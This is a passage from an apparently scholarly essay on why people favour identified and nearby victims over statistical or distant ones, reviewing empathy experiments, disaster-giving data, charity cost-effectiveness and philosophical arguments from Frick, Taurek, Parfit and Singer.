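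But the averages come from only the 154 people whose answers had a clear switching point, which probably excluded anyone who chose the present person whatever the odds. The result also changed when Law and colleagues reversed the question and fixed the odds for the future person. A life in 100 years then counted for 73 per cent as much as a present one. When the choice was between one present life and ten future lives, someone trying to save as many people as possible would accept a 5 per cent chance of saving the ten in place of a 50 per cent chance of saving the one. Participants wanted a 51.8 per cent chance, even when the delay was only 100 years. They hardly took the number of lives into account, which is scope insensitivity again, so their answers are a poor guide to the exact value they place on the future.

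Law and colleagues told 1,803 people that experts were either 10 or 90 per cent certain that efforts today could reduce long-term risks. People who read the higher figure became much more confident themselves (d = 1.2), but their concern and support for action on behalf of future generations rose only slightly (d between 0.13 and 0.24). Doubt about whether such efforts work seems to explain some of the preference for the present, but there is no good estimate of how much of the rest is due to feeling.

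### How far ahead does concern reach?

Many people say they care about the distant future. In Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, 603 Americans said how many future generations we should consider when we make collective decisions, counting each generation as 25 years. Most participants belonged to a group whose average answer was about nine generations, or 225 years. The standard deviation was nearly twice the average, so a few very large answers must have raised the average, and a typical person probably named fewer generations. The question also began by calling the duty to protect future generations a universal value, which probably discouraged people from answering "none".

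When Law and colleagues asked people directly about obligation and concern for future people, both fell almost to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. According to their summary of earlier work, 20 to 25 per cent of people feel strong concern for future people however far away they are. In the survey about collective decisions, people with this concern named an average of 19 generations.

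While developing the questionnaire that identifies this minority, some of the same researchers asked 903 Americans how far they agreed, for example, that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Agreement fell clearly with distance in time only when the same person rated several dates. People who first answered about the next 100 years scored 6.10 out of 7 on average, and people who first answered about 10,000 years from now scored 6.05. But people who began at 100 years had dropped to 5.52 by the time they reached 10,000. The statements were easy to agree with, which left little room for first answers to differ. Still, comparison lowered people's concern for the more distant future here, whereas in Kogut and Ritov's experiments it removed or reversed their preference for a single child over a group. Seeing the options side by side seems to draw attention to whatever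 differs between them, and people think that a group's size should count in its favour and its distance in time against it.

Distance in time also does not always reduce helping. Smith (2024), in *From Ethics to Empathy*, pooled 235 comparisons from experiments on charities and other good causes. Causes that were socially distant from the participants got less support (d = −0.20), but distance in time made almost no difference (d = −0.01, from 71 comparisons). That average probably mixes different things, because Smith counts delays in the action as well as delays in its effects. People may promise to give next year because next year's money feels easier to part with, regardless of how much they care about those who will suffer then. Few appeals concern suffering as far off as the 200 years in Coleman and DeSteno's work. Wording matters too, since people asked to choose between present and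 future lives show no preference for the present when the question is put in certain ways.

People may even favour the future in some states of mind. *It's Only a Matter of Time*, by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, reports that people would normally be expected to allocate less to others in the future than to others in the present, but that this reversed after they were prompted to think about death. The researchers attribute the reversal to the wish to leave a legacy. Psychologists have had trouble replicating other effects of reminders of death, so somebody should repeat this study with a large sample before anyone relies on it. If the result holds up, people have a motive for helping future people that doesn't depend on feeling their suffering.

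### Rescue and prevention

A secure cover on the well in Texas would have prevented Jessica McClure's fall, but it would not have made the news. Prevention arouses little emotion because there is no identifiable victim. Before an accident, no particular child is in danger. If the cover works, nobody can say which child it saved, and even that child's parents don't know. In a rescue, people can picture the victim, and they share in the relief when it succeeds.

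If this explanation is right, people neglect prevention because they can't picture anyone it helps, and we should expect them to support it when they can picture someone. The pesticide story in Jenni and Loewenstein's study fits this, because one particular person was in danger and raters preferred prevention. But raters had another good reason to prefer it, since never being poisoned is better than being poisoned and cured.

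Other evidence suggests that emotion only partly explains why people favour rescue over prevention. If the emotional pull of a victim were the main reason, adding a victim to an appeal should reliably raise donations, and in the large replications it didn't. The benefits of prevention also tend to come later and be less visible. Cropper and colleagues note that most environmental programmes save lives by reducing exposure to pollutants that would otherwise kill people many years later. Their median respondent valued saving six lives in 25 years the same as saving one now. By that standard, a rule that prevents cancers 25 years from now would have to save more than six times as many people as an emergency programme of the same cost to win support, even if neither programme featured an identifiable victim.

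A preference for rescue may also rest on principle. Some philosophers defend a "rule of rescue", which holds that identifiable people in immediate danger have a special claim to help. Someone who accepts this rule could choose the rescue calmly.

### Where the beggar's money goes

In some cities, gangs send children out to beg and take most of what they collect. A tourist who gives one of these children money sees her relief. But each gift also adds a little to the gang's income and encourages it to send out more children, so much of the harm falls on children the tourist will never meet. Ransom works in a similar way, because paying it frees one hostage but makes it more profitable to take the next.

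A tourist who has never heard of such gangs is mistaken about the facts, and emotion is to blame only if it discouraged them from asking. Emotion is more clearly to blame if the tourist knows about the gang and gives anyway because they can't bear to see the girl's face. On Batson's account this looks like personal distress, which the tourist could relieve equally well by giving or by walking away. Compassion aims at the girl's welfare, so it gives the tourist a reason to care what happens to the money. But compassion for this girl does not extend to children the gang has yet to recruit.

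Refusing isn't obviously right either. A girl who brings back nothing may be punished that night, and many children beg for themselves or their families, with no gang involved. A single gift also changes a gang's income very little. The harm it does depends on who controls the money and how they respond to earning more, and the tourist can't learn either from the child's expression. Giving the same sum to a local organisation that is good at getting children off the streets avoids paying the gang, but the girl may get nothing that day.

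## What empathy does to the sharing out of limited help

Moving one person up a waiting list pushes someone else back, whereas a tourist who gives a coin to one begging child does not displace another. If a clinic can treat only five patients this month, treating a sixth first makes one of the five wait, and that patient may be in greater need. In an everyday example that Loewenstein and Small take from Batson, an employer has one promotion to offer. Fairness favours the better-qualified candidate, but compassion favours one whose mother has just died.

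Most experiments on identified victims measured how much people give, and in the larger ones identifying a victim hardly changed the average amount. These results don't show whether empathy for someone changes who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone.

### Moving Sheri up the list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments that set compassion against fairness. In the better-known one, students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness. She was on the waiting list of a charity that paid for treatment to improve dying children's remaining time. The students could leave her where she was or move her into a group that would get help immediately. Moving her would further delay help for the children ahead of her, who were in greater need or had waited longer. The students did not know that Sheri was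 fictional.

Each student got one of the two instructions that Batson's team later used in the interviews with Julie and Harold. *The Positive (and Negative) Psychology of Empathy* (Konrath and Grynberg, 2013) gives the usual wording, in which one group is told to "try to imagine how the person being interviewed feels" and the other to "try not to get caught up in any emotions". Of the students asked to imagine Sheri's feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those asked to stay objective.

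That is a huge difference by the standards of this field, where a single photograph may shift an average donation by a few cents, but the experiment leaves some doubt about its cause. No group heard the interview without instructions, so part of the gap may come from the request for detachment, which is not how people normally listen to a sick child. Students whom a researcher had just asked to imagine Sheri's feelings may also have guessed what the researcher expected when they got the chance to help her a few minutes later. And the students heard only from Sheri. Nobody asked them to imagine how the children ahead of her on the list felt. If someone had, some students might have left the order of the list unchanged, which would suggest that the result had more to do with hearing from only one child and less to do with empathy as such.

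In the other experiment, each participant acted as a supervisor and assigned two workers to two tasks, one more pleasant than the other. One worker, Participant C, had sent a note about a personal problem. Supervisors who had not done the empathy exercise tended to use a fair method, such as tossing a coin. Those who had imagined C's feelings were significantly more likely to give C the pleasant task.

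Batson and his co-authors also asked these supervisors what they thought of such favouritism. Those who had favoured C agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral, so compassion had apparently not persuaded them that C deserved the better task. Batson et al. therefore describe compassion and the wish to uphold justice as independent motives, which sometimes lead to the same choice and sometimes conflict.

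The supervisors may not have acted against their own considered judgement. Someone can think an act is less fair, and to that extent less moral, but still think that a miserable person's need for some cheer matters more. Philosophers disagree about whether the students who moved Sheri did wrong.

The main weakness is the small amount of evidence. Each condition had at most a few dozen students, and the two papers that Konrath and Grynberg cite for the claim that empathy diverts resources to one person at a larger group's expense both come from Batson's own team. Given how the findings about Rokia and about Kogut and Ritov's eight children fared when other researchers used bigger samples, the study behind the 73 per cent figure needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on the exact number. Even if the difference of 40 percentage points shrank a good deal, it could still matter.

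### When a whole group loses

Batson's team extended the idea to social dilemmas, situations in which everyone does better if all contribute but each person does better by holding back. Suppose four people have $10 each, and a common fund doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally. A $10 contribution becomes $20, and each member gets $5, so keeping the $10 is better for the contributor but worse for the group. If the contributor instead gives the $10 directly to a member who is in trouble, that member gets $10 rather than $5, the other two get nothing, and the group ends up with $10 less than if the money had gone into the fund.

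Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, argue that giving shared resources to someone out of empathy can, in some circumstances, threaten the collective good more than selfishness does. One reason may be that people disapprove of selfishness but hardly notice favoritism that comes from empathy. In a 1999 experiment, Batson's group found that people kept less money for themselves when others would see their decision, but still diverted money to the person they felt for. The aunt in one of Konrath and Grynberg's examples, who hires her less qualified nephew, can tell herself that she is being kind.

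When only two people are involved, empathy can serve the common good. Konrath and Grynberg describe an experiment with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Participants knew that their partner had already betrayed them. Of those who had imagined the partner's feelings, 45 per cent still cooperated, compared with 5 per cent of those who had stayed objective. The partner was the only other member of the group, so empathy for the partner could not lead participants to neglect anyone else in it.

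The exercise does not always change what people do. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* used a common perspective-taking exercise before a dictator game with real money, and people who did the exercise shared no more than people who did not. One difference from the Sheri experiment is that givers in the dictator game gave up their own money, whereas the students who moved Sheri made other children wait longer. If that explains the contrast, empathy may distort decisions most among people who hand out things that aren't theirs, such as officials, doctors and managers. This is a guess from two quite different experiments, but it would be easy to test.

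### Ending pain or prolonging life

Empathy for one person can also affect which kind of help that person gets. Most experiments can't show this, because the help they offer is good for the victim in every way. Rescuing a drowning child, for example, ends her terror and saves her life. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, looked for cases in which the same help doesn't both relieve suffering and prolong life.

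In her first experiment, 203 people gave the initials of either a friend or someone they had seen but never met, then read a story about that person. In one version, CC has a terminal disease and is in constant pain when a fire breaks out in her flat. She can't escape, and the flames are burning her. Participants rated whether it would be better for falling debris to kill her instantly (1) or for firefighters to carry her out alive (7). They favoured rescue less for friends (average 3.95) than for strangers (4.56; d = 0.29, p = .042).

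A friend differs from a stranger in many ways, so a second experiment kept the victim the same and changed the participants' point of view. Jenkins's team approached 220 people near a subway station and asked about half to imagine what the victim would see, hear and feel, and the rest to imagine watching from above. Those who took the victim's viewpoint gave an average rating of 3.90, against 4.51 for the others (again d = 0.29). In a third experiment, with 167 people, the accident either left the victim awake and in agony or knocked him unconscious just before the decision. Participants favoured rescue more when he was unconscious (4.74 against 3.82, d = 0.44).

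The third result is the strongest statistically and also the oddest. The stories were identical apart from the loss of consciousness, and a man who has passed out will presumably wake up with the same wounds. Yet participants thought his life was more worth saving when he was unconscious than when he was screaming. Some of them may have reasoned that he would at least be spared the pain of the rescue, but present suffering also seems to have swayed participants more than later suffering.

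Jenkins concludes that empathy makes people put ending suffering ahead of prolonging life, but her data leave it unclear whether feeling causes this. In the first experiment, she combined six questions into one empathy score. Three asked how much pain the victim was in before, during and after the accident, and three asked about participants' reactions, such as how far they felt the victim's pain and how sorry they were. When she separated the two sets, people who estimated more pain were more willing to let the victim die, while people who reacted more strongly were somewhat more in favour of rescue. Estimating someone's pain is closer to perspective-taking than to affective empathy or compassion. Perhaps imagining being in a fire simply convinces people that being burned is worse than they had thought, and they then make a reasonable judgement about it.

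That reading would also make it harder to call the preference a distortion. A dying woman in constant pain might agree with a friend who would prefer her to die quickly. Participants in these experiments couldn't ask her, and Jenkins asked them only which outcome was better, not what they would do. Jenkins tentatively suggests that doctors with less empathy might be more inclined to prolong a suffering patient's life. Empathy might similarly sway a committee dividing a health budget between pain relief and life-extending drugs, though Jenkins's participants never had to choose between patients.

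Some older evidence suggests that compassion can take account of a person's future, at least when help would plainly harm them later and refusing it wouldn't mean watching them suffer immediate, serious harm. Konrath and Grynberg report a 1995 study by Sibicky, Schroeder and Dovidio in which help would benefit someone in the short run but harm them later. People who had been led to feel compassion were less likely to give that help.

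### Money that follows the news

After rescuers brought Jessica McClure out of the well in October 1987, the public sent her more than $700,000. She needed a series of operations, so some of the money met a real need, but nobody had calculated how much she needed, and no donor could know how much others had already sent. When thousands of strangers respond to the same child, they may each give a sensible amount and together give far too much.

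Loewenstein and Small give other examples of lopsided generosity. Families who lost someone in the attacks of 11 September 2001 received a generous assistance fund, while the families of people killed in the Oklahoma City bombing did not. Donors earmarked much of the money they gave after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, so charities could not spend it elsewhere. Loewenstein and Small suspect that this left less money for the many people made destitute by an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later.

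The best-documented case began on 2 September 2015, when newspapers and websites around the world published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who had drowned, lying face down on a Turkish beach. By then the war in Syria had killed more than 200,000 people. Paul Slovic and his colleagues reported in 2017 that donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose from about $3,900 a day in the week before the photograph to about $214,000 a day in the week after, some 55 times as much. Most of the increase had disappeared within about six weeks.

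The child in the picture was dead, and the money went to refugees in general, so a single identified victim drew help to many statistical ones. The distortion was in the timing of the donations, since refugees needed roughly as much help in August as in September. A charity that gets a year's income in a few days, without knowing whether more will follow, has trouble renting warehouses or hiring nurses. Slovic's team also found that about ten times as many people signed up for monthly gifts in September as in August. Monthly gifts continue until the donor cancels them, so part of the response probably outlasted the feeling behind it.

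In Moche and colleagues' hospital experiment, a letter about a girl who had died of cancer lowered offers, which seems to show the reverse. But everyone in that experiment read an appeal, whereas the photograph of Alan Kurdi reached millions of people who weren't thinking about Syria. Some of them learned from it for the first time how refugees were dying. The photograph also came with front-page coverage, charity appeals, politicians' speeches and friends posting that they had just given. Any of these could raise donations among people who felt nothing in particular for the boy. The McClure case has the same problem, because the child's story came with live television pictures. Isolating the effect of empathy would require two disasters with equal publicity, only one of which had an identifiable victim, and there is no such pair.

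Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In a 2007 study, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined the American government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Reporters go to the worst disasters, so comparing those that got on television with those that didn't would prove little. Eisensee and Strömberg looked instead at what else was in the news, such as the Olympic Games, which take up time in news broadcasts but don't make a disaster any less deadly. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief to disasters that coincided with other big stories. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of American aid as one on an ordinary day.

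This is good evidence that coverage affects who gets help for reasons unrelated to need. The role of empathy is less clear. Television pictures may move officials, or move voters who then press officials to act. But officials may also want to be seen to act on whatever is in the news, or may not hear about a disaster that nobody reports.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose a donor has $100,000 and can spend it either on an operation for one named child, who will die without it, or on a programme that prevents deaths from malaria. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has in recent years estimated that its top charities avert a death for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per death averted, the programme would prevent 20 deaths, and the operation would prevent one if it were certain to work. To favour the operation, the donor would therefore have to value the named child's life more than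 20 times as much as the life of a child who would otherwise die of malaria.

Operations are rarely certain to work. If *c* is the programme's cost per death averted and *p* is the amount by which the operation raises the child's chance of survival, then the weight *w* that the donor must give her is

w > 100,000 / (p × c)

If an operation raises her chances from 30 to 80 per cent, *p* is 0.5 and the weight required doubles. The table shows how much the answer depends on both figures. The last row assumes a programme about half as good as the worst of GiveWell's recent estimates.

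| Cost per death averted | Deaths averted by $100,000 | Weight needed if the operation is certain to work | Weight needed if it adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

GiveWell's figures depend on uncertain estimates, such as how many nets people use and how many deaths nets prevent, so $5,000 is not exact. But the programme would have to cost twenty times GiveWell's estimate per death prevented for the two options to be equally cost-effective.

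A parent might readily give her own child a weight of 20, but few people seem to give a stranger that much. The preference for children at home and the original gap between Rokia and the statistics were both far below 20 to 1. Gifts do not directly measure how much people think a life is worth. Still, it seems unlikely that someone who pays for the operation has decided that each of the twenty other children counts for a twentieth as much, since most donors never make this comparison.

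### Bad allocation without strong feelings

Many donors would also underestimate how much charities differ in effectiveness if they compared them. Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people in 2020 how much more good the most effective charities helping the global poor do per dollar than the average one. Members of the public estimated about 1.5 times, while experts estimated about 100 times. Committed effective altruists, who try to use their money to do as much good as possible, estimated about 30 times.

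The experts' figure is also an opinion, and the true ratio may be well below 100. But the gap between their estimate and the public's is so large that it could explain a great deal of poor giving, even by donors who aren't swayed by emotion. Someone who believes the ratio is 1.5 thinks that $100 to an average charity does as much good as $67 to the best one, so choosing the charity with the more touching story seems to do little harm. If the experts are right, that $100 does only as much good as $1 given to the best charity. When Caviola's team told people how large the difference was, those people gave more to the effective charity, which suggests that ignorance was part of the problem.

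Besides the preference for children in one's own country, Chan and Feldman tested several other biases in giving that Baron and Szymanska had described in 2011. Participants divided money between two charities. They favoured the one that spent less on advertising and overheads (d = 0.70), even though both saved the same number of people for the same money. They also favoured a charity that had cost less to run in the past (d = 0.59), although a new donation would do equal good at either. The estimate for past costs is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 1.02.

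This evidence alone does not show that these two preferences reduce the good that donations do. If two charities are equally effective, giving everything to the thriftier one loses nothing. But people may be using overheads as a stand-in for effectiveness, and so may also favour the thriftier charity when it does less good. Earlier work by Caviola's team found that people who saw one charity at a time gave more to those with low overheads, whatever their effectiveness, and that this preference disappeared when people saw the charities together. Participants in Chan and Feldman's experiment saw both charities and still preferred low overheads, perhaps because nothing else separated the two. They also preferred a charity whose overheads another donor had already covered (d = 0.60), even when both charities spent the same amount on overheads and did the same amount of good.

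Chan and Feldman found a small preference for paying for a cause through voluntary donations rather than taxes (d = 0.29), though they have doubts about whether their questions measured this properly. The preference is consistent with Schelling's example, in which hospitals depended on a sales tax.

The preference for diversification is different, because it reduces the good that donations do. When one charity was more efficient than the other, participants still gave part of their money to the less efficient one (d = 0.63), and the effect was larger when the less efficient charity ran several projects and the more efficient one ran only one (d = 1.18). In the original study, Baron and Szymanska asked people which division was right and which was most efficient. When each charity ran one project, the answers differed. People knew that the less efficient charity would do less with the money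 but thought it right to give it a share anyway, apparently out of a sense of fairness to the charities. Their motive differed from that of Batson's students, whose compassion for one child led them to treat other children unfairly.

The figure of 1.18 probably overstates how strongly people hold this view. The most efficient answer was to give the weaker charity nothing, so any careless or confused answer that gave it something counts as a preference for spreading money around.

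## Whether favouring the identified and the near is a mistake

A donor who pays for one named child's operation, when the same money would have prevented twenty deaths from malaria, may have all the facts right. Anyone who calls the choice a mistake needs a moral argument, and the usual one judges the donor by the standard of impartiality:

1. Every life matters equally, so strangers in equal need have equal claims on a helper.
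2. A claim is no stronger because the helper knows who the person is, or because the person is nearby.
3. A helper who can't meet every claim should meet the strongest ones, and as many of those as possible.

If all this is true, favouring an identified or nearby person is a mistake whenever it means that stronger claims, or more claims of equal strength, go unmet.

According to Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, the bioethicist Dan Brock holds that anyone who ranks identified lives above statistical ones must show that the ranking is compatible with valuing everybody equally. Glover argues similarly about distance in *Poverty, Distance and Two Dimensions of Ethics*. He writes that if we can help people effectively, their being far away changes neither their needs nor their moral claims on us, though we are much less moved by them.

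The argument is against acting on compassion for the girl in the photograph when others lose more as a result, not against the compassion itself. It also doesn't depend on how common such favouritism is among donors, since a health ministry still has to choose between a known patient and a prevention programme.

### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Suppose that a miner is stuck underground and will certainly die unless her employer pays for a rescue. The same money would pay for repairs that remove a 0.2 per cent risk of death from each of 1,000 other miners. The rescue saves one life and the repairs save two on average, so the argument from equal claims favours the repairs. (Two is only the average. If the risks are independent and the repairs don't happen, there is about a 14 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 dies, a 27 per cent chance that one does, and a 59 per cent chance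 that two or more do.)

The main defence of the rescue comes from contractualism, a moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is right if one could justify it to every person by principles nobody could reasonably reject. People object only on their own behalf, so a million people with headaches can't pool their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

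The philosopher Johann Frick extended this theory to risk in 2015. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's reasoning with the example of a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if all were given the second vaccine, so a contractualist who compares outcomes would choose the first, because death is worse than a paralysed leg.

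Frick thinks this is wrong, because a guardian who cared only about one child would choose the riskier vaccine for her. Suppose perfect health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine, which leaves each child with a paralysed leg, is worth 8 to her. The risky one gives her a 0.999 chance of perfect health and otherwise death, so it is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. The doctors could tell even the parents of a child who died that the risky vaccine had been the best choice for her, given what anybody knew.

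Frick therefore measures claims by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In the mine, one person stands to lose her whole chance of living, and each of the others stands to lose 0.2 percentage points. Nearly everyone would save one person from certain death rather than remove a 0.2 per cent risk from one other person. Frick argues that adding 999 more people with equally weak claims doesn't strengthen any of those claims, so the company should pay for the rescue. (His own example has 100 other miners, whose risk would fall from 3 per cent to 1, which also comes to two expected deaths.) Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* disputes Brock and Daniel Wikler's view that equal worth rules out any priority for AIDS patients who need drugs over the larger number of people whom prevention would save.

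Under this defence, the stranded miner's claim takes priority because the whole risk falls on her, not because anyone knows her name. But whether a risk falls on one person or many can depend on what the helper happens to know, and Rüger bases his main objection on this.

Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages, each in a separate glass box. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box with thin glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes with thick glass, which will crack and disfigure the hostages inside for life. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her, since none of the other 25 faces anything nearly as bad as death. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows which hostage is in the thin one. If an unharmed life is worth 10, a life with the disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, shooting at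 the thin box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. On Frick's view, you should now let the villain kill whoever is in the thin box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter, and it is hard to think of a reason. One person still dies to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, which is the sort of trade that contractualists wanted to rule out.

In other cases, Frick's view seems to favour known victims too much. If we could either rescue one miner or cut the risk of death for 1,000 others from 3 per cent to 1, the view would favour the rescue, even though cutting the risk would prevent 20 expected deaths. Francis's *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) describes a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of dying, so on Frick's view it is better to save one Californian who is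 certain to die than to save the 800 New Yorkers.

Frick accepts that his theory goes too far here, and says that reasons to promote people's wellbeing can outweigh fairness to individuals. Francis replies that if reasons of wellbeing can settle such cases correctly, it isn't clear why we need reasons of fairness too. Rüger similarly doubts how much a theory is worth if its defenders turn to another whenever they dislike its answers. The philosopher Bastian Steuwer, whom Francis cites, seems to think the verdict in favour of the Californian is defensible, at least if the lottery is truly random and the New Yorkers' fates aren't simply unknown.

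A simpler argument for favouring identified people is that prevention gives each person only a tiny benefit. *Statistical Victims and the Value of Security*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, replies with the case of a gang that exposes ten million people to a one in a million risk of death each, or about ten deaths in all. If the police capture the gang, they save some people it would have killed, and each of them benefits as much as a child pulled from a well. A commenter objected that these large benefits appear only if we count outcomes, and that if we count prospects there are ten million small benefits. That is true, but anyone who counts prospects then has to explain why the lives saved shouldn't count, when both sides agree that the police have saved them.

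In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Caspar Hare (2012) asks whom we wrong, beginning with cases that have a definite victim, as when you ignore someone's SOS. Statistical victims don't fit this pattern easily. Suppose a company skips repairs that would have cut 100 miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1, and three miners die. The repairs would probably have saved two of the three, but nobody can say which two, and perhaps there is no fact about it. None of the families can truthfully say that their relative would have lived. The company may still have done wrong, and not knowing whom the repairs would have saved seems a poor reason to care less about the deaths. Stefánsson suggests that Hare's position may, at most, support a very weak priority for identified people.

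Norman Daniels, who wrote *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), also thinks the priority is weak. In 2015 he argued that someone who bears a whole risk alone is worse off than people who share one, which is a reason to help that person first. But he thought this reason might only break ties. If the repairs would save one life on average, Daniels could choose the rescue, but if they would save slightly more than one, he would choose the repairs. He would therefore choose the repairs for the 1,000 miners.

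Stefánsson looks for a position between Frick's and Daniels's. He proposes that increasing someone's chance of survival usually matters more, morally, the lower that chance was before, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none. This would also explain why we should toss a coin when two patients need the same kidney, since giving each a half chance would be worth more than giving one a certainty and the other no chance.

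He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but taking the square root of each person's chance of survival shows how the idea works. Rescuing the stranded miner raises her chance from 0 to 1, which adds 1 unit of value. Removing a 0.2 per cent risk from one of the others adds 1 − √0.998, or 0.0010005, so the repairs add 1.0005 across all 1,000. Preventing one certain death is then worth almost exactly as much as preventing two statistical ones. With a cube root, the repairs would add only 0.67, so the rescue would be better, but neither formula would justify putting one Californian ahead of 800 New Yorkers.

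The curve also gives different results for rich and poor places. If the 1,000 had only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year, cutting their risk by the same 0.2 percentage points would add 1.41 units on the square-root curve. Stefánsson sees this as an advantage of his proposal, because he thinks poor countries, where everyone's risk is high, have less reason to fund expensive rescues.

His view is compatible with equal worth, because any of the miners would get the same priority if she were the one underground. He doubts that the same is true of the philosopher Michael Slote's view. Slote thinks we are justified in spending more on definite people in the present because empathy responds more to them, but some unlucky people evoke nobody's empathy.

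The weak point in Stefánsson's proposal is that its basic idea doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The decision in the mine depends on whether one certain death should weigh as much as two statistical deaths or three, and the basic idea is compatible with either. He also allows that the value of an extra chance may rise again when a person is very close to certain survival. The 1,000 miners are in that range, so this would strengthen the case for the repairs.

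### Five lives or one

The argument from equal claims also assumes that numbers matter, which Taurek (1977) denies in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines owning a supply of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Most of us would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, and he would do the same for one against fifty.

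When someone tells David that it is worse for five people to die than for one, Taurek thinks David is entitled to ask "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does, but nobody suffers five deaths. In a house fire, Taurek would save five valued objects rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people because of what they themselves stand to lose, and none of the five stands to lose more than David. He says he can empathise with each of the six, and he wants to give them all the same chance.

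If Taurek is right, people who offer the same sum to save one sick child or eight needn't be making a mistake, and scope insensitivity may sometimes be a sound moral attitude. Few philosophers have followed him that far. Even someone who shares his wish to treat the six equally can choose among several methods:

| Method | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
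| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw one of the six names and save that person's side | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The name draw gives every person one ticket and still favours the larger group, so it treats people equally without ignoring numbers.

Scanlon, drawing on Frances Kamm, argues for saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose one stranger is in danger on each side, so that their claims balance, and then a second person joins one side. If we still toss a coin, we decide as we would have without her, and she can complain that we gave her life no weight. Her presence should therefore break the tie. Michael Otsuka and others dispute this argument, partly because it seems to let two people's claims combine after all. But her complaint is fair, and it concerns only how we treated her own claim.

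Parfit (1978) replies more directly in *Innumerate Ethics*. He argues that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person, and if each counts for one, more people count for more. He also questions one of Taurek's inferences. Taurek thinks that you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life, and infers that a third party could also choose to save your arm. Parfit asks whether some difference between you and the third party makes this inference fail, and one obvious difference is that you would lose the arm.

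### Friends, family and fellow citizens

Taurek argues for his view partly from friendship. If David were his friend, Taurek might well give him the drug rather than save five strangers, and he doesn't think this would be wrong. He argues that a duty to save the five must be weak if it disappears whenever the drug's owner likes someone else.

One could conclude instead that the duty is real but that people have a limited permission to depart from it, as Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). On his account, people may give their own concerns more weight than an impartial observer would, up to some multiple. If the multiple were ten, Taurek could save David rather than five strangers, but not rather than fifty.

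Bernard Williams considers a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man needs to reflect that morality allows husbands to save their wives, he has had "one thought too many". Scheffler later argued that such partiality isn't a mistake, because valuing a friendship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a reason to do things for that friend. If so, people whose lives matter equally have equal claims only on strangers, and a daughter has claims on her father that other children don't.

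These arguments don't justify a donor's preference for Rokia over a child known only as a statistic. Compassion for a stranger in a photograph can resemble attachment, but the donor has no history with Rokia and has made her no promises, so they lack the kind of relationship that Williams and Scheffler were defending.

Peter Singer made the best-known argument against giving weight to distance. If you pass a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. In 1972 Singer used this example to argue that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we should. He thought it made no difference whether the person in need was ten yards or ten thousand miles away, except that we may know better how to help someone close to us.

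Singer's drowning child argument works better against favouring the near than against favouring the identified, because the child is herself an identified victim facing certain death. Famine relief usually improves many people's chances a little. Someone who agreed with Frick could rescue the child and still deny that people whose risk would fall only slightly have an equally strong claim to help. Singer's critics also point out that the rescue ends when the child is safe, whereas the poor will still need help tomorrow, so the same principle could require donors to give away most of what they have. The argument also doesn't settle whether people may favour their family, since few people would expect a mother to choose at random between saving her own child and saving a stranger's.

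Many people think they owe more to fellow citizens than to other strangers. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, replies that thinkers in many times and places have found it equally obvious that we owe more to people of our own race or religion. Contemporary ethicists don't accept that conviction as evidence, and he sees no reason to treat the conviction about citizens differently.

Singer's reply works against an appeal to intuition alone, but there are other arguments for favouring fellow citizens. One is that they pay into common funds and live under the same laws. Robert Goodin suggested in 1988 that special duties are a way of dividing up general ones, just as a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor so that nobody goes without. On that account, a rich country may look after its own citizens first only if other countries are able to look after theirs. A donor who gives to a charity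 at home because poor people abroad have their own governments should therefore ask whether those governments can afford to help.

### Common funds

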